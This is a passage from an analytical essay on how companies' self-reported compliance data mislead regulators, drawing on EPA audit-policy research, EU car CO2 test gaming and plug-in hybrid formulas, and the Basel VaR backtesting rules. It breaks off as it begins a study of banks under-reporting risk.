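# Company Compliance Reports as Evidence for Regulators: How the Signal Is Distorted and How Audits Can Correct It

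## How regulators learn from company reports, and how the signal goes wrong

Compliance data are what a company tells a regulator about its own conduct or results, such as test scores, a carmaker's emissions measurements, a bank's estimates of its own risks or an AI developer's incident reports. Regulators use these data to enforce existing rules. They also learn from them when deciding whether a rule has worked, whether to tighten it and where to send inspectors. The data then act as a training signal, like the examples an engineer uses to fit a machine-learning model. The important difference is that companies read the rules and have a stake in what the regulator concludes, so their data may change in response, while the engineer's examples stay the same after the model is fitted.

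Suppose a regulator requires chemical plants to report every spill. The number of spills at each plant depends partly on how carefully it runs its tanks. Managers decide which spills to report and how to describe them. The regulator adds up the reports to estimate how common spills are. If the estimate is high, it raises the fines or requires thicker tanks. If the estimate is low, it leaves the rule alone and sends its inspectors elsewhere. The plants can then change how they run their tanks, what they report, or both. The next year's figures reflect the combined effect of these changes, and the regulator uses them to revise its estimate, which completes the feedback loop.

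Strategic reporting means choosing what, when or how to report in order to influence the regulator. The report may be false, but even a true one can distort what the regulator learns. For example, a plant that measures its emissions on the cleanest day of the month reports a true number that understates its usual emissions.

### Why regulators rely on companies' own reports

Inspection is expensive. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) noted that about half of the states lacked the resources to meet their inspection commitments, according to *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007), an early draft of research on companies that report their own violations. The Environmental Working Group found hundreds of "significant" and "high priority" facilities that had gone two years without an inspection. Even when inspectors visit, they see the plant only briefly.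 The company monitors it all year, mostly out of outsiders' sight, and its engineers know which equipment tends to malfunction.

All this helps a regulator only if a report gives some indication of how the company behaves. The EPA's Audit Policy, launched in 1995, gave researchers a chance to test whether it does. Under the policy, the EPA can reduce or waive the penalty for a facility that finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent a repeat. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

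Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a later draft, compared facilities subject to the Clean Air Act that disclosed with similar ones that did not. They matched the two groups on industry and on inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two preceding years. That left 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. They then compared how the two groups' records changed over the following five years. They measured environmental performance by the number of one-time releases, meaning toxic emissions outside routine operations, such as those from a ruptured tank. Facilities had averaged 1.7 of these a year. After disclosure, the number fell by 20% relative to the matched group, or about 0.35 releases a year. Regulators also inspected the disclosing facilities 17% less often.

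The averages combine two groups with different results. Among facilities with a clean recent record, disclosure preceded a 23% fall in releases and a 23% fall in inspections. Facilities with a recent citation showed a 7% fall in releases that was not statistically significant, and no detectable fall in inspections. Disclosure was therefore informative when the regulator read it together with the company's history, but it was very weak evidence of reform in a company with a bad record.

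Toffel and Short argue that a company's admission of guilt is good news because the company has to pay for internal checks and then take the risk of showing the regulator a violation that might otherwise have stayed hidden. A code of conduct, by contrast, costs very little, so careful and careless companies alike can adopt one, and the regulator learns nothing from it.

The published article, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), concluded that firms that disclosed went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance, and that the lighter enforcement they received appeared warranted. The evidence in the earlier drafts leaves some doubt about this conclusion. The 2007 draft found that inspections after a disclosure were more than twice as likely to find no violation, but Toffel and Short acknowledge there that inspectors may go easier on companies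 they have come to like. The count of one-time releases avoids that problem, but it comes from the Toxic Release Inventory, a database that the facilities themselves fill in. A plant that has just begun regular audits ought to notice more releases, so any bias may well understate the improvement. Still, the 2008 draft had no measurement of releases that was outside the reporting company's control.

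Through disclosures under its Audit Policy, the EPA also learned mostly about milder violations. *Corporate self policing and the environment* covers all 551 companies that used the policy in the two years to September 2000 and a random sample of 551 whose violations regulators had discovered. In this study, large companies were more likely than small ones to use the policy, and disclosures tended to concern lapses in reporting. Serious emissions and permit violations were less common, partly because the policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm.

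### What a count of reports can hide

A regulator that counts incident reports is looking at the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

Exposure is the amount of activity that could have led to harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the share of that activity that did lead to harm. The reporting rate is the share of real events that end up in the regulator's data.

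Suppose a product has 1,000 deployments and causes harm in 10% of them. If companies report 80% of these 100 harms, the regulator receives 80 reports. The regulator then introduces a harsher penalty for reported harms. Companies change nothing about the product, but they become more reluctant to report, and the reporting rate falls to 40%. The next year, the regulator receives 40 reports and concludes that the penalty has halved the harm, although there are still 100 harms. The number of reports alone can't show whether harm has fallen, because several different combinations of harm rate and reporting rate would produce the same 40 reports.

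| What happened after the new penalty | Deployments | Harm rate | Harms | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Companies report less | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| The product becomes safer | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Companies deploy less | 500 | 10% | 50 | 80% | 40 |

The number of reports can fall even as harm increases. If the harm rate rose to 15% and the reporting rate dropped to 20%, the regulator would receive 30 reports of 150 harms. Collecting more company reports would not reveal the problem, because the same reporting rate would affect them all, but a modest outside check would. Suppose the regulator examines 200 of the 1,000 deployments at random and finds 20 harms, 8 of which appear in the companies' reports. Allowing for sampling error, it can now estimate the harm rate at 10% and the reporting rate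 at 40%, and it knows that the penalty did not work.

A company's reporting rate is the share of harms it notices multiplied by the share of those it reports. A company that notices half of its harms and reports 80% of those has a reporting rate of 40%, the same as a company that notices every harm and reports 40% of them. Punishing concealment could raise the second company's rate to 100%, but on its own it could raise the first company's rate to at most 50%, because a company cannot report harms it has not noticed.

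Stricter enforcement may also make companies look less hard for problems. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model a firm that can pay to test its product, as a drug maker does in a clinical trial. The firm cannot forge a good result, but it can hide a bad one at the risk of a fine. Stricter enforcement makes hidden results rarer, but it also reduces testing. The expected fine makes testing less attractive to a firm that would have hidden bad news. Good monitoring also makes buyers think better of a firm that has produced no evidence, since it probably has nothing to hide, so the firm loses less by never testing. In some versions of the model, a higher chance of detection does more harm than good even when the extra monitoring costs nothing. This is a theoretical result about sellers and buyers, but a regulator faces much the same difficulty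 when companies stop reporting bad news.

### When reporting pays

Economists have a simple account of when a company that has broken a rule will admit it. It comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, and from Malik, who analysed self-reporting independently in an article of 1993. In Kaplow and Shavell's model a company that reports a violation pays a penalty *r* for certain, and the regulator does not examine it. A company that keeps quiet faces an examination with probability *p*, and a fine *s* if it has committed a violation. A company that cares only about average cost will report if, and only if,

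*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

If a company that hides a violation has a 10% chance of being examined and fined $1 million, hiding it costs $100,000 on average. The company will report the violation if the penalty for reporting is $80,000 and keep quiet if it is $120,000.

The regulator benefits from self-reporting because it doesn't need to examine companies that report themselves. Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 200 commit a violation. Without self-reporting, a 10% examination rate means 100 examinations. If the regulator sets the penalty for self-reported violations at $100,000, violators expect to pay the same amount as before, so deterrence is unchanged. The 200 violators now report themselves, and the regulator examines 10% of the other 800, which means 80 examinations instead of 100. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they replace an uncertain penalty with a known one.

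Self-reporting works only if companies face a threat of examination. Suppose the regulator, pleased with the flow of reports, cuts the examination rate from 10% to 8%. The expected cost of silence falls to $80,000, which is less than the $100,000 penalty for reporting, so no violator in the model has a reason to report. The evidence on how strongly real companies respond to this threat is mixed. In earlier work summarised in their 2007 draft, Toffel and Short found that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or prosecution. *Corporate self policing and the environment* reports no evidence of such an effect. The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement, since companies whose violations regulators had already discovered had probably also been inspected many times.

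The condition leaves out what the regulator does with the report afterwards. The following example, with invented numbers, extends Kaplow and Shavell's model to include this. Suppose a report costs the company $80,000 in penalties and also raises the chance of a stricter rule by two percentage points. If that rule would cost the company $2 million, the report adds an expected cost of $40,000, bringing the total to $120,000. Staying silent carries a 10% chance of detection, which would bring the $1 million fine and the same $40,000, for an expected cost of $104,000. Reporting used to cost the company $20,000 less than silence but now costs $16,000 more, although the fine and the examination rate have not changed. In symbols, with *k* for the expected cost a report adds through the stricter rule, the company reports if *r* + *k* ≤ *p* × (*s* + *k*).

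The regulator could restore honest reporting by cutting the penalty for a report to $64,000 or by examining about 12% of silent companies. But leniency isn't always enough. If a report raised the chance of the rule by six points, *k* would be $120,000, so even a company with a complete amnesty would lose more by reporting ($120,000) than by keeping quiet ($112,000). If Toffel and Short are right about costly signals, reducing what a company loses by reporting also makes reports less useful for telling careful companies from careless ones. Reporting may also have hidden costs besides the stricter rule. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag" that called for closer scrutiny.

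A stricter rule usually raises costs for every company in the industry, so companies can pass part of the increase on to customers. Each may therefore lose well under $2 million, and a company that can comply more cheaply than its rivals might even welcome the rule. A single report also hardly changes the regulator's estimate when several hundred companies report, though it may settle the estimate when only four do. The temptation to keep quiet for fear of a new rule should therefore be strongest in industries with few companies, provided they cannot pass on the cost.

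No one seems to have a general answer here. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) shows that competition can overturn results that hold for a single firm. In its model, when audits cost the same for firms of any size, adopting self-reporting raises compliance in competitive markets and lowers it in concentrated ones. When large firms cost more to audit, it lowers compliance in competitive markets and raises it in concentrated ones. The model leaves out companies' fear of future rules, so how rivals affect that fear is still open to argument.

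### Five failures that recur

Learning from company reports tends to go wrong in five ways: the measure stops tracking what it was meant to track, companies inflate the baseline, events go unreported, regulators receive too many reports, and inspection data reinforce earlier suspicions.

Goodhart's law describes drift. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...", as quoted by Gamba and Hennesy in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*. In other words, a measure becomes less reliable once someone uses it as a target. A laboratory test may track pollution on the road quite well before the law sets a limit for it. Once there is a limit, engineers work to improve the test result, which can improve a good deal more than air quality does.

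An inflated baseline distorts regulation before the target is set. Economists call it a ratchet effect when companies hide good performance, or inflate a starting level, because the regulator will base the next standard on it. The term comes from studies of Soviet planning, where managers had good reason to hold output back because a factory that beat its quota could expect a higher one the next year. Companies have the same incentive when a rule requires them to improve on their own reported figures. A plant that emits 100 tonnes and must cut 10% from its baseline has to get down to 90 tonnes. If it can report a baseline of 115 tonnes, its limit becomes 103.5 tonnes and it already complies. Carmakers in Europe had an opportunity to inflate their baselines in this way.

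Unreported events lower the count, as in the arithmetic above, and they also skew the data because they are seldom a random selection. A selection effect is the distortion that results when some events are more likely than others to enter the data. An AI incident, for example, has to pass several stages before it reaches a public database. Some of the selection is lawful. Every reporting duty has a reporting threshold, the legal definition of which events a company must report, and a company can often move an event across that threshold by describing the event differently.

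A regulator that severely punishes companies for failing to report harms can end up with too many reports. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments with 100 harms, suppose that companies, afraid of missing one, report all 100 along with 500 events that harmed nobody. The reporting rate is now 100%, but if the regulator has the staff to investigate only 60 reports, chosen at random, it will find about 10 real harms. With the original 80 reports, all of them genuine, the same 60 investigations would have found 60.

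Inspection data can also mislead regulators, through a feedback loop. Suppose two groups of factories break the rules equally often, so that one inspection in ten finds a violation, but the regulator distrusts one group. It inspects that group 90 times and the other 10 times, and records nine violations in the first and one in the second. If it then allocates next year's inspections by the number of recorded violations, it will keep targeting the group it already distrusts, a problem tax authorities have also had. The reduction in inspections that Toffel and Short found at facilities with clean records carries the same risk. Fewer visits lead to fewer recorded violations, however well the plant complies, so its record stays clean and it continues to receive fewer visits.

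### Why refitting does not repair the data

A regulator that suspects gaming may hope to correct for it by re-estimating its model on the new, gamed data. Gamba and Hennesy study this approach in credit scoring. A lender starts with records from borrowers who had no reason to manipulate them, and uses these to estimate how well a figure such as the ratio of a firm's assets to its debts predicts repayment. It then announces a scoring formula. Each new borrower can raise the reported figure by a fixed amount, at a cost that varies between borrowers and that the lender cannot see. Borrowers inflate the figure if doing so saves them more in interest than it costs, and weak borrowers have the most to save.

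A reported ratio of 3 can now come from a firm whose ratio is 3 or from one whose ratio is 2. When the lender refits its formula, the estimated coefficients fall, and the new formula predicts the right repayment rate on average for firms that report a 3, but it gives both kinds of firm the same prediction. Gamba and Hennesy split the prediction error into the error from using the wrong formula and the error that would remain under the best possible formula for the reported figure. Refitting removes only the first, and uneven manipulation has increased the second. The refitted formula also changes the next borrowers' incentives, so the data shift again. This process can settle on a formula that stays stable from one group of borrowers to the next, but even that formula can't recover the information that was in the clean figure.

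The exception is when every borrower inflates the figure by the same amount. The ranking of borrowers then stays the same, and the lender can restore the original accuracy by refitting its formula once to subtract the inflation. Regulators can seldom count on such uniformity, because companies differ in how easily and how willingly they adjust their numbers. A lender also eventually learns who repaid and can fit its formula to that, whereas a regulator that gets both the risk estimate and the record of harm from the same company has no separate outcome to fit to.

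## Carbon dioxide tests for European cars

A car's carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so anyone who knows how much fuel drivers buy and how far they travel can check the manufacturer's figure independently. The European Union (EU) nevertheless based its targets on laboratory results that manufacturers obtained and declared, and for years its rules left out the independent check.

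Until 2009 the EU relied mainly on a voluntary agreement, in which carmakers' associations promised to cut the average new car's emissions to 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre (g/km). Suarez, Komnos and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific arm, report in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (2023) that the carmakers missed this target. The EU then set binding targets for its whole fleet of new cars of 130 g/km from 2015 and 95 g/km from 2020. Each manufacturer has to keep the sales-weighted average emissions of its new cars under its own limit, which depends on how heavy those cars are.

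When the EU announced the binding rules in 2007, carmakers faced an average fine of €1,250 per vehicle if they left their fleets unchanged, according to *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2016). Between 2008 and 2010, France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands also tied car taxes to the same laboratory figures.

### What the old test allowed

The old test, the New European Driving Cycle, dates from the 1970s. A professional driver takes the car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers while instruments capture the exhaust. The rollers have to imitate the drag of air and tyres, so testers first let a car coast on a track and measure how quickly it slows.

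Outside facilities ran the tests, but the carmakers paid them, and the rules did not expressly forbid carmakers to modify the cars they submitted. According to the press and industry accounts that Reynaert and Sallee collected, manufacturers removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors, taped over seams in the bodywork, and over-inflated the tyres or fitted special ones that rolled more easily. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently at exactly the speeds used in the test. Suarez and colleagues explain that a manufacturer could also apply one declared value to other versions of the car whose emissions were up to 4% higher. A company could therefore report exactly what the laboratory measured and still give the regulator a figure well below what its customers' cars emitted.

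### Fuel cards as an outside check

Reynaert and Sallee obtained their road data from Travelcard, a Dutch company whose fuel payment cards are used mostly by employees who drive company cars. At each filling station visit, Travelcard recorded the licence plate and the litres bought, and the driver typed in the odometer reading. The records cover 66 million visits between January 2004 and May 2015. Many odometer readings were missing or plainly wrong, so Reynaert and Sallee discarded unreliable records, leaving 24 million visits by about 266,000 drivers in some 2,700 types of car. Discarding fewer records changed the estimated size of the gap but not its growth.

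They divided the litres bought by the distance since the last visit to get fuel use on the road, and then calculated

gap = (fuel use on the road − official fuel use) ÷ official fuel use

A car rated at 4 litres per 100 km that burns 6 litres has a gap of 50%.

For cars released between 1998 and 2006, the gap stayed between about 12% and 20%. It then rose to almost 55% for cars released in 2014. Official fuel use fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, while fuel use on the road fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the improvement in the official ratings was false. They put the real fall in new cars' carbon dioxide emissions since 2010 at about 6 g/km, compared with the 17 g/km that the European Commission reported.

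After 2007, fines and taxes came to depend on the laboratory test. The test had supplied the fuel-economy labels on new cars throughout the period, so labelling cannot explain why the gap grew. This is an example of Goodhart's law with a fairly clear before and after. The gap grew at all ten of the brands with the most data, and the spread between models hardly widened, which points to an industry-wide practice. However, there was no comparison group of cars outside the rules, so the case for gaming rests on the timing and on ruling out other explanations.

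### How much comes from driving conditions

Manufacturers can fairly reply that no laboratory reproduces cold mornings, traffic jams and hard acceleration. Even before the targets existed, cars used at least a tenth more fuel on the road than in the test. Reynaert and Sallee found that about 62% of the variation in fuel use on the road was between types of car, 10% was between drivers of the same type of car, and 27% was between one driver's fill-ups, which includes the effects of weather, traffic and mistyped odometer readings. Most of their drivers had employers who paid for the fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people.

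All this affects the size of the gap much more than its growth. Driving conditions could have quadrupled the gap only if they had deteriorated dramatically, and the rise remained when Reynaert and Sallee controlled for car model and the month and year of driving. They also considered whether people drive more carelessly when a car is cheap to run. If so, diesel cars, which are about 30% more efficient than petrol cars, should have shown a much larger gap, but the difference was too small to explain the trend.

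*Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reports and rejects another industry argument, that the percentage gap grows only because cars have become more efficient. Efficiency can explain some of the growth, since a fixed amount of extra fuel is a larger share of a smaller total. But if cars always burned 0.9 litres more on the road than in the laboratory, the gap would be 15% for a car rated at 6.2 litres and 23% for one rated at 4 litres, far below 55%.

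### Who gained and who lost

In Reynaert and Sallee's model, a firm can improve a car's rating by making the car more efficient or by gaming the test, and both cost money. A tighter target makes each gram cut from the rating worth more, so the firm games more, unless the target reduces its sales so much that the fixed cost of gaming becomes too high per car.

Gaming the tests leads buyers to choose cars on false information, which always hurts them. It also changes prices. Without an emissions rule, the firm can charge more for a car with a misleadingly good rating. Under a strict rule, gaming saves the firm the cost of complying honestly, and the firm passes part of that saving on to buyers.

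To find out which effect is larger, Reynaert and Sallee simulated the Dutch car market of 2007, assuming that every manufacturer understated fuel use by 5% and that buyers were fully deceived. The right-hand column below compares this market with one in which every firm meets a required 5% cut honestly, by adjusting prices to sell more of its efficient models.

| Effect of gaming by all firms | No emissions rule | Rule requiring a 5% cut |
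|---|---|---|
| Buyers' loss from false information, per household | €17 | €17 |
| Effect of prices on buyers, per household | €8 loss | €225 gain |
| Net effect on buyers, per household | €25 loss | €208 gain |
| Average profit | +9% | +16% |
| Emissions per vehicle | +0.4% | +5.8% |

So carmakers and their customers gained from gaming the rule, at the expense of everyone exposed to climate change. Emissions ended up higher than they would have been without the rule, because buyers who believed the ratings bought more cars and chose ones that used more fuel. The published version of the study, *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), also found that buyers gain on balance under a wide range of assumptions.

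Regulators often count on angry customers to keep firms honest, but these customers had little to be angry about. Competition also strengthened the incentive to game. Under the rule, a firm that gamed while all others were honest raised its profit by 38%, and a firm that stayed honest while all others gamed lost 16%. Reynaert and Sallee argue that a fuel tax would be easier to enforce. Drivers pay it at the pump whatever the laboratory reported, so they would want ratings they could trust.

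### Inflating the starting level

In 2017 the EU began replacing the old test with a stricter one, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicle Test Procedure. It has a longer and more dynamic driving cycle, a more realistic vehicle weight and fewer loopholes. The existing target of 95 g/km was still based on the old test, so until the end of 2020 each new car had an official value from each test. For 2025 and 2030 the Commission proposed percentage cuts from a 2021 starting level, and that level would depend on the results of the new test in 2020.

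Manufacturers now had reason to want a low figure on the old test and a high one on the new test for the same car. The German research institute Öko-Institut had warned in *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* that the Commission had unintentionally created a huge incentive to raise the starting level.

In July 2018 the Commission reported signs that this was happening. *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (Müller, 2018) reports that manufacturers declared emissions on average 4.5% higher than they had measured in their own tests, and up to 13% higher for some models. The new rules forbade manufacturers to declare less than they had measured but did not limit how much more they could declare. The Commission also had evidence that manufacturers were preparing cars to emit more in the tests. Its working paper, which Transport & Environment obtained and quoted, described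 some tests that began with a depleted battery, so that the engine burned extra fuel to charge it, and others in which the system that switches the engine off at a standstill did not operate. The paper estimated the effect of such preparation at about 5%, on top of the inflated declarations.

Suppose a car's true emissions are 100 g/km, so a 15% cut should bring them down to 85. If the manufacturer declares 105, a 15% cut from that figure sets the limit at 89.25. The real cut is then only 10.75%, and more than a quarter of the intended improvement is lost. If the manufacturer also prepares the test car in a way that raises its measured emissions by about 5%, the starting level is about 110 and the limit about 93.5, which leaves a real cut of about 6.5%.

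This is a ratchet effect, and it reverses the bias under the old test. A regulator that had learned from the old test to expect understated emissions, and so adjusted carmakers' figures upwards, would have made the new baseline less accurate.

The manufacturers denied inflating their results. Volkswagen pointed out that independent institutions supervised its tests, and PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën, said there was "no cheating". The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) argued that a company would only harm itself by overstating its cars' CO2 emissions, because most member states tax cars on them. But it said it "generally agrees" with the Commission's proposed remedies, according to Autovista24's *EU Commission wary of inflated CO2 levels in WLTP testing* (2018).

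Transport & Environment inferred from the same tax argument that the carmakers must have colluded, since inflating alone would have hurt any one of them. But the rules gave each company a reason to inflate its figures even if the others did not. The EU converted the targets for 2021 to 2024 to the new test using each manufacturer's own ratio of new results to old ones. A company that overstated its 2020 emissions by 5% got a target about 5% looser, and could meet part of it by declaring accurately afterwards. The starting level for 2025, by contrast, is an average over the whole industry. A company with a tenth of the market that inflated its figures by 5% would have raised that level by only about 0.5%, and its rivals would have shared the benefit.

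### Building the baseline from measured values

The EU changed the rule before the new baseline took effect. It required manufacturers to submit both the measured and the declared value for every car registered in 2020, and it based the targets from 2025 onwards on the measured values. Using data on 11.4 million cars, Suarez and colleagues found that declared values exceeded measured ones by 4.8% on average, close to the Commission's early estimate. The measured starting level was 110.1 g/km, which gives a 2025 target of 93.6 g/km. Declared values would have given a target of about 98 g/km.

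Suarez and colleagues note that manufacturers leave a margin to keep production cars from failing later checks, so the 4.8% doesn't prove bad faith. But Hyundai and Kia averaged less than 2%, while Seat and Ford's main European company exceeded 6%. Caution therefore probably doesn't explain the whole margin.

The repair was incomplete in two ways. Declared values still determined the targets for 2021 to 2024, and measured values still depended on how the test was run. Comparing declared and measured values exposes a company that adds 5% to its declarations, but not one that sends a car to the laboratory with a flat battery, because the measurement already includes the extra fuel.

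### Fuel meters on board

New cars registered since 2021, and new vans since 2022, must carry a meter that records their fuel use, according to a European Commission report on the new test. Carmakers still install the meters, but they don't choose the route, the weather or the driver, and the meters run all year, like a factory's smokestack monitor. National authorities must also test cars already in use to verify their official values.

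In the first results, petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted 23.7% more CO2 on the road than in the new test, and diesel cars 18.1% more, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. A 2026 report by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, put the gap for cars with combustion engines, including hybrids that cannot be plugged in, at 18% for those registered in 2021 and 2022 and 19% for those registered in 2023. In 2018 Transport & Environment had cited a forecast that the gap under the new test would widen from 23% in 2020 to 31% by 2025, but it had barely widened by 2023. One would expect a steady gap if it came mainly from driving conditions, so the manufacturers' argument is stronger for these cars than it was under the old test.

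The Dutch fuel cards covered an unrepresentative group of drivers, but their records could still show that the official figures were drifting, as long as the group drove in much the same way from year to year. To set a target or a formula, however, the regulator needs the right level as well as the right trend. The meter data in the ICCT's comparison cover between 13% and 54% of registered cars, depending on the year and the type of car, so it matters which cars are missing.

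### The formula for plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains, and a petrol or diesel engine. Its official emissions depend on the utility factor, the share of driving that the regulator assumes takes place on electricity:

official CO2 = utility factor × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − utility factor) × CO2 in engine mode

The formula assumed that owners of hybrids registered from 2021 to 2023 drove electrically 84% of the time, according to Transport & Environment (2025), but the meters recorded 27%. For a car that emits nothing in battery mode and 160 g/km in engine mode, the assumed share gives an official value of about 26 g/km, while the recorded share gives 117 g/km.

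The ICCT found that the gap between plug-in hybrids' on-road and official CO2 emissions grew from 265% for cars registered in 2021 to 401% for those registered in 2023, which means the 2023 cars emitted about five times the official value. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 g/km on the road and 24 g/km in the official tests.

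A carmaker can benefit from this error without misreporting anything. With a fleet target of 93.6 g/km, one hybrid counted at 24 g/km offsets a petrol car rated at 163 g/km. The ICCT estimates that hybrids registered between 2021 and 2025 will emit about 100 million tonnes more CO2 over their lifetimes than the official figures show, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026).

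Much of the hybrid gap exists because many owners seldom plug in, but the design of the cars also contributes. Transport & Environment found that hybrids emit 68 g/km even in electric mode, because the electric motor is often too weak and the engine cuts in. How much each cause contributes hardly matters for setting the formula, since the utility factor is a prediction of how people will drive and the meter readings showed that it was wrong.

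The EU planned to lower the share of driving that plug-in hybrids are assumed to do on electric power, in two steps, to bring official CO2 values closer to actual use. The first step took effect in 2025 for new models and in 2026 for existing ones. In September 2025, the carmakers' lobby demanded that the EU cancel its efforts to close the gap between official and actual emissions, according to Electric Cars Report's *Plug-in hybrids now emit five times, on average, what official tests claim* (2025). The Commission kept its plan at first, and in June 2026 it announced that the second step would begin on 29 November.

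On 28 November 2026, one day before the deadline, the Commission proposed to keep the 2025 formula until the start of 2030 and then use real-world driving data. It cited "continuity and consistency" and less paperwork for carmakers (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). According to *Good on Paper*, an independent analysis (LeRaffl, 2026), the freeze would cover hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km and apply retroactively from 29 November.

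Hybrids registered in 2023 emitted 5% more on the road than those registered in 2021, although their electric range was 25% longer, according to Transport & Environment. Carmakers say that drivers now cover more distance on electricity, but these averages suggest otherwise. Peter Mock, the ICCT's Europe director, told EVMagz that even the 2025 formula does not estimate road emissions accurately. The emissions averages include many cars with shorter ranges, however, so they do not show how the hybrids covered by the freeze perform. Meter data could show this if the Commission published results by electric range. The EU committee responsible for the technical rules is due to vote on the freeze on 8 December 2026.

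## Banks' own risk models under the Basel rules

A bank's capital is its funding from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators want riskier banks to hold more capital, but banks usually find it cheaper to borrow. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks estimate much of their own risk, so these banks, like the carmakers, supply the figures used to set their limits. Regulators are better placed with banks than with carmakers in one respect, because they can compare a bank's estimate of its trading risk with its actual profit or loss the next day.

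### Why regulators accepted banks' models

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards, which national regulators then write into their own rules. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad groups, each with a fixed capital requirement. Critics soon objected that this gave banks a reason to choose the riskier loans within a group, since those earned more interest but needed no more capital than safe ones (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*).

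In 1993 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposed a standard formula for the risk that market prices will move against a bank's trading positions. Banks asked to use their own existing models instead, and in 1996 the committee agreed, provided they met strict standards for managing risk. In 2007 its second agreement, Basel II, extended this approach to loans. A bank that knows its positions and borrowers in detail ought to measure their risk better than a formula written for all banks. But when the estimate determines how much capital the bank needs, the bank also has a reason to make it low.

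### Value at risk and the 1996 backtest

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects not to exceed over a set period, at a set level of confidence, if its holdings stay the same. A one-day VaR of $10 million at 99% confidence means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred, but it does not measure how much more the bank could lose on that day.

Under the 1996 rules, a bank needed capital of at least three times its ten-day VaR. Banks typically calculate the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, so a bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million would need about $95 million in capital. If it reported $8 million instead, it would need only about $76 million.

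To discourage this, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) requires banks to compare each one-day VaR with the trading result that follows. Every quarter, the bank counts the days in the past year on which it lost more than its VaR. An accurate model with a 99% estimate should produce an average of 2.5 of these breaches a year, given about 250 trading days.

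A bank with up to four breaches is in the green zone and keeps its multiplier of 3. Five to nine breaches put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises in steps from 3.4 to 3.85. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 4. The supervisor may then forbid the bank to use the model.

If breaches on different days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* breaches with an accurate model is

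P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the chances for zero to four breaches gives 89.2%, so an honest bank has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck. Among 20 banks with accurate models, about two would be in the yellow zone at any time.

The table compares this with models that understate risk. The zone percentages follow from the committee's figures. The second column assumes daily results are normally distributed.

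| Share of days the model really covers | Understatement of VaR | Expected breaches a year | Green zone | Yellow zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | none | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 12% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 19% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 29% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank that understates its VaR by 12% therefore has a 44% chance of passing as honest. The test catches large understatements far more reliably. A longer record would make the test more accurate, so a firm can weaken a test of this kind by keeping the sample small.

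The financial penalty is also mild. If supervisors apply the multipliers automatically, an honest bank needs capital of 3.05 times its true VaR on average. A bank that understates its VaR by 12% faces a higher average multiplier of 3.32, but on only 88% of its true VaR, so it needs capital of 2.93 times its true VaR. It saves about 4% even after the penalties, and the saving comes before the penalty. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the extra scrutiny in the yellow zone and the threat of losing permission to use its own model, which this calculation leaves out.

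The committee created the yellow zone because no single cut-off could clear accurate models and catch all the inaccurate ones. A bank in this zone faces a higher multiplier unless it can show that its model is sound, for example by showing that markets suddenly became more volatile. The comparison also leaves some room for judgement, because customer fees can offset trading losses and hide a weak model, while trades made during the day can cause losses that the estimate never covered. The committee urged banks to develop a second test based on the result they would have had if their positions had not changed overnight.

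### Trading risk when capital is short

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used breaches to test whether banks understate risk when they most need to save capital. They collected VaR figures and breach counts from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013, for a total of 497 quarterly observations.

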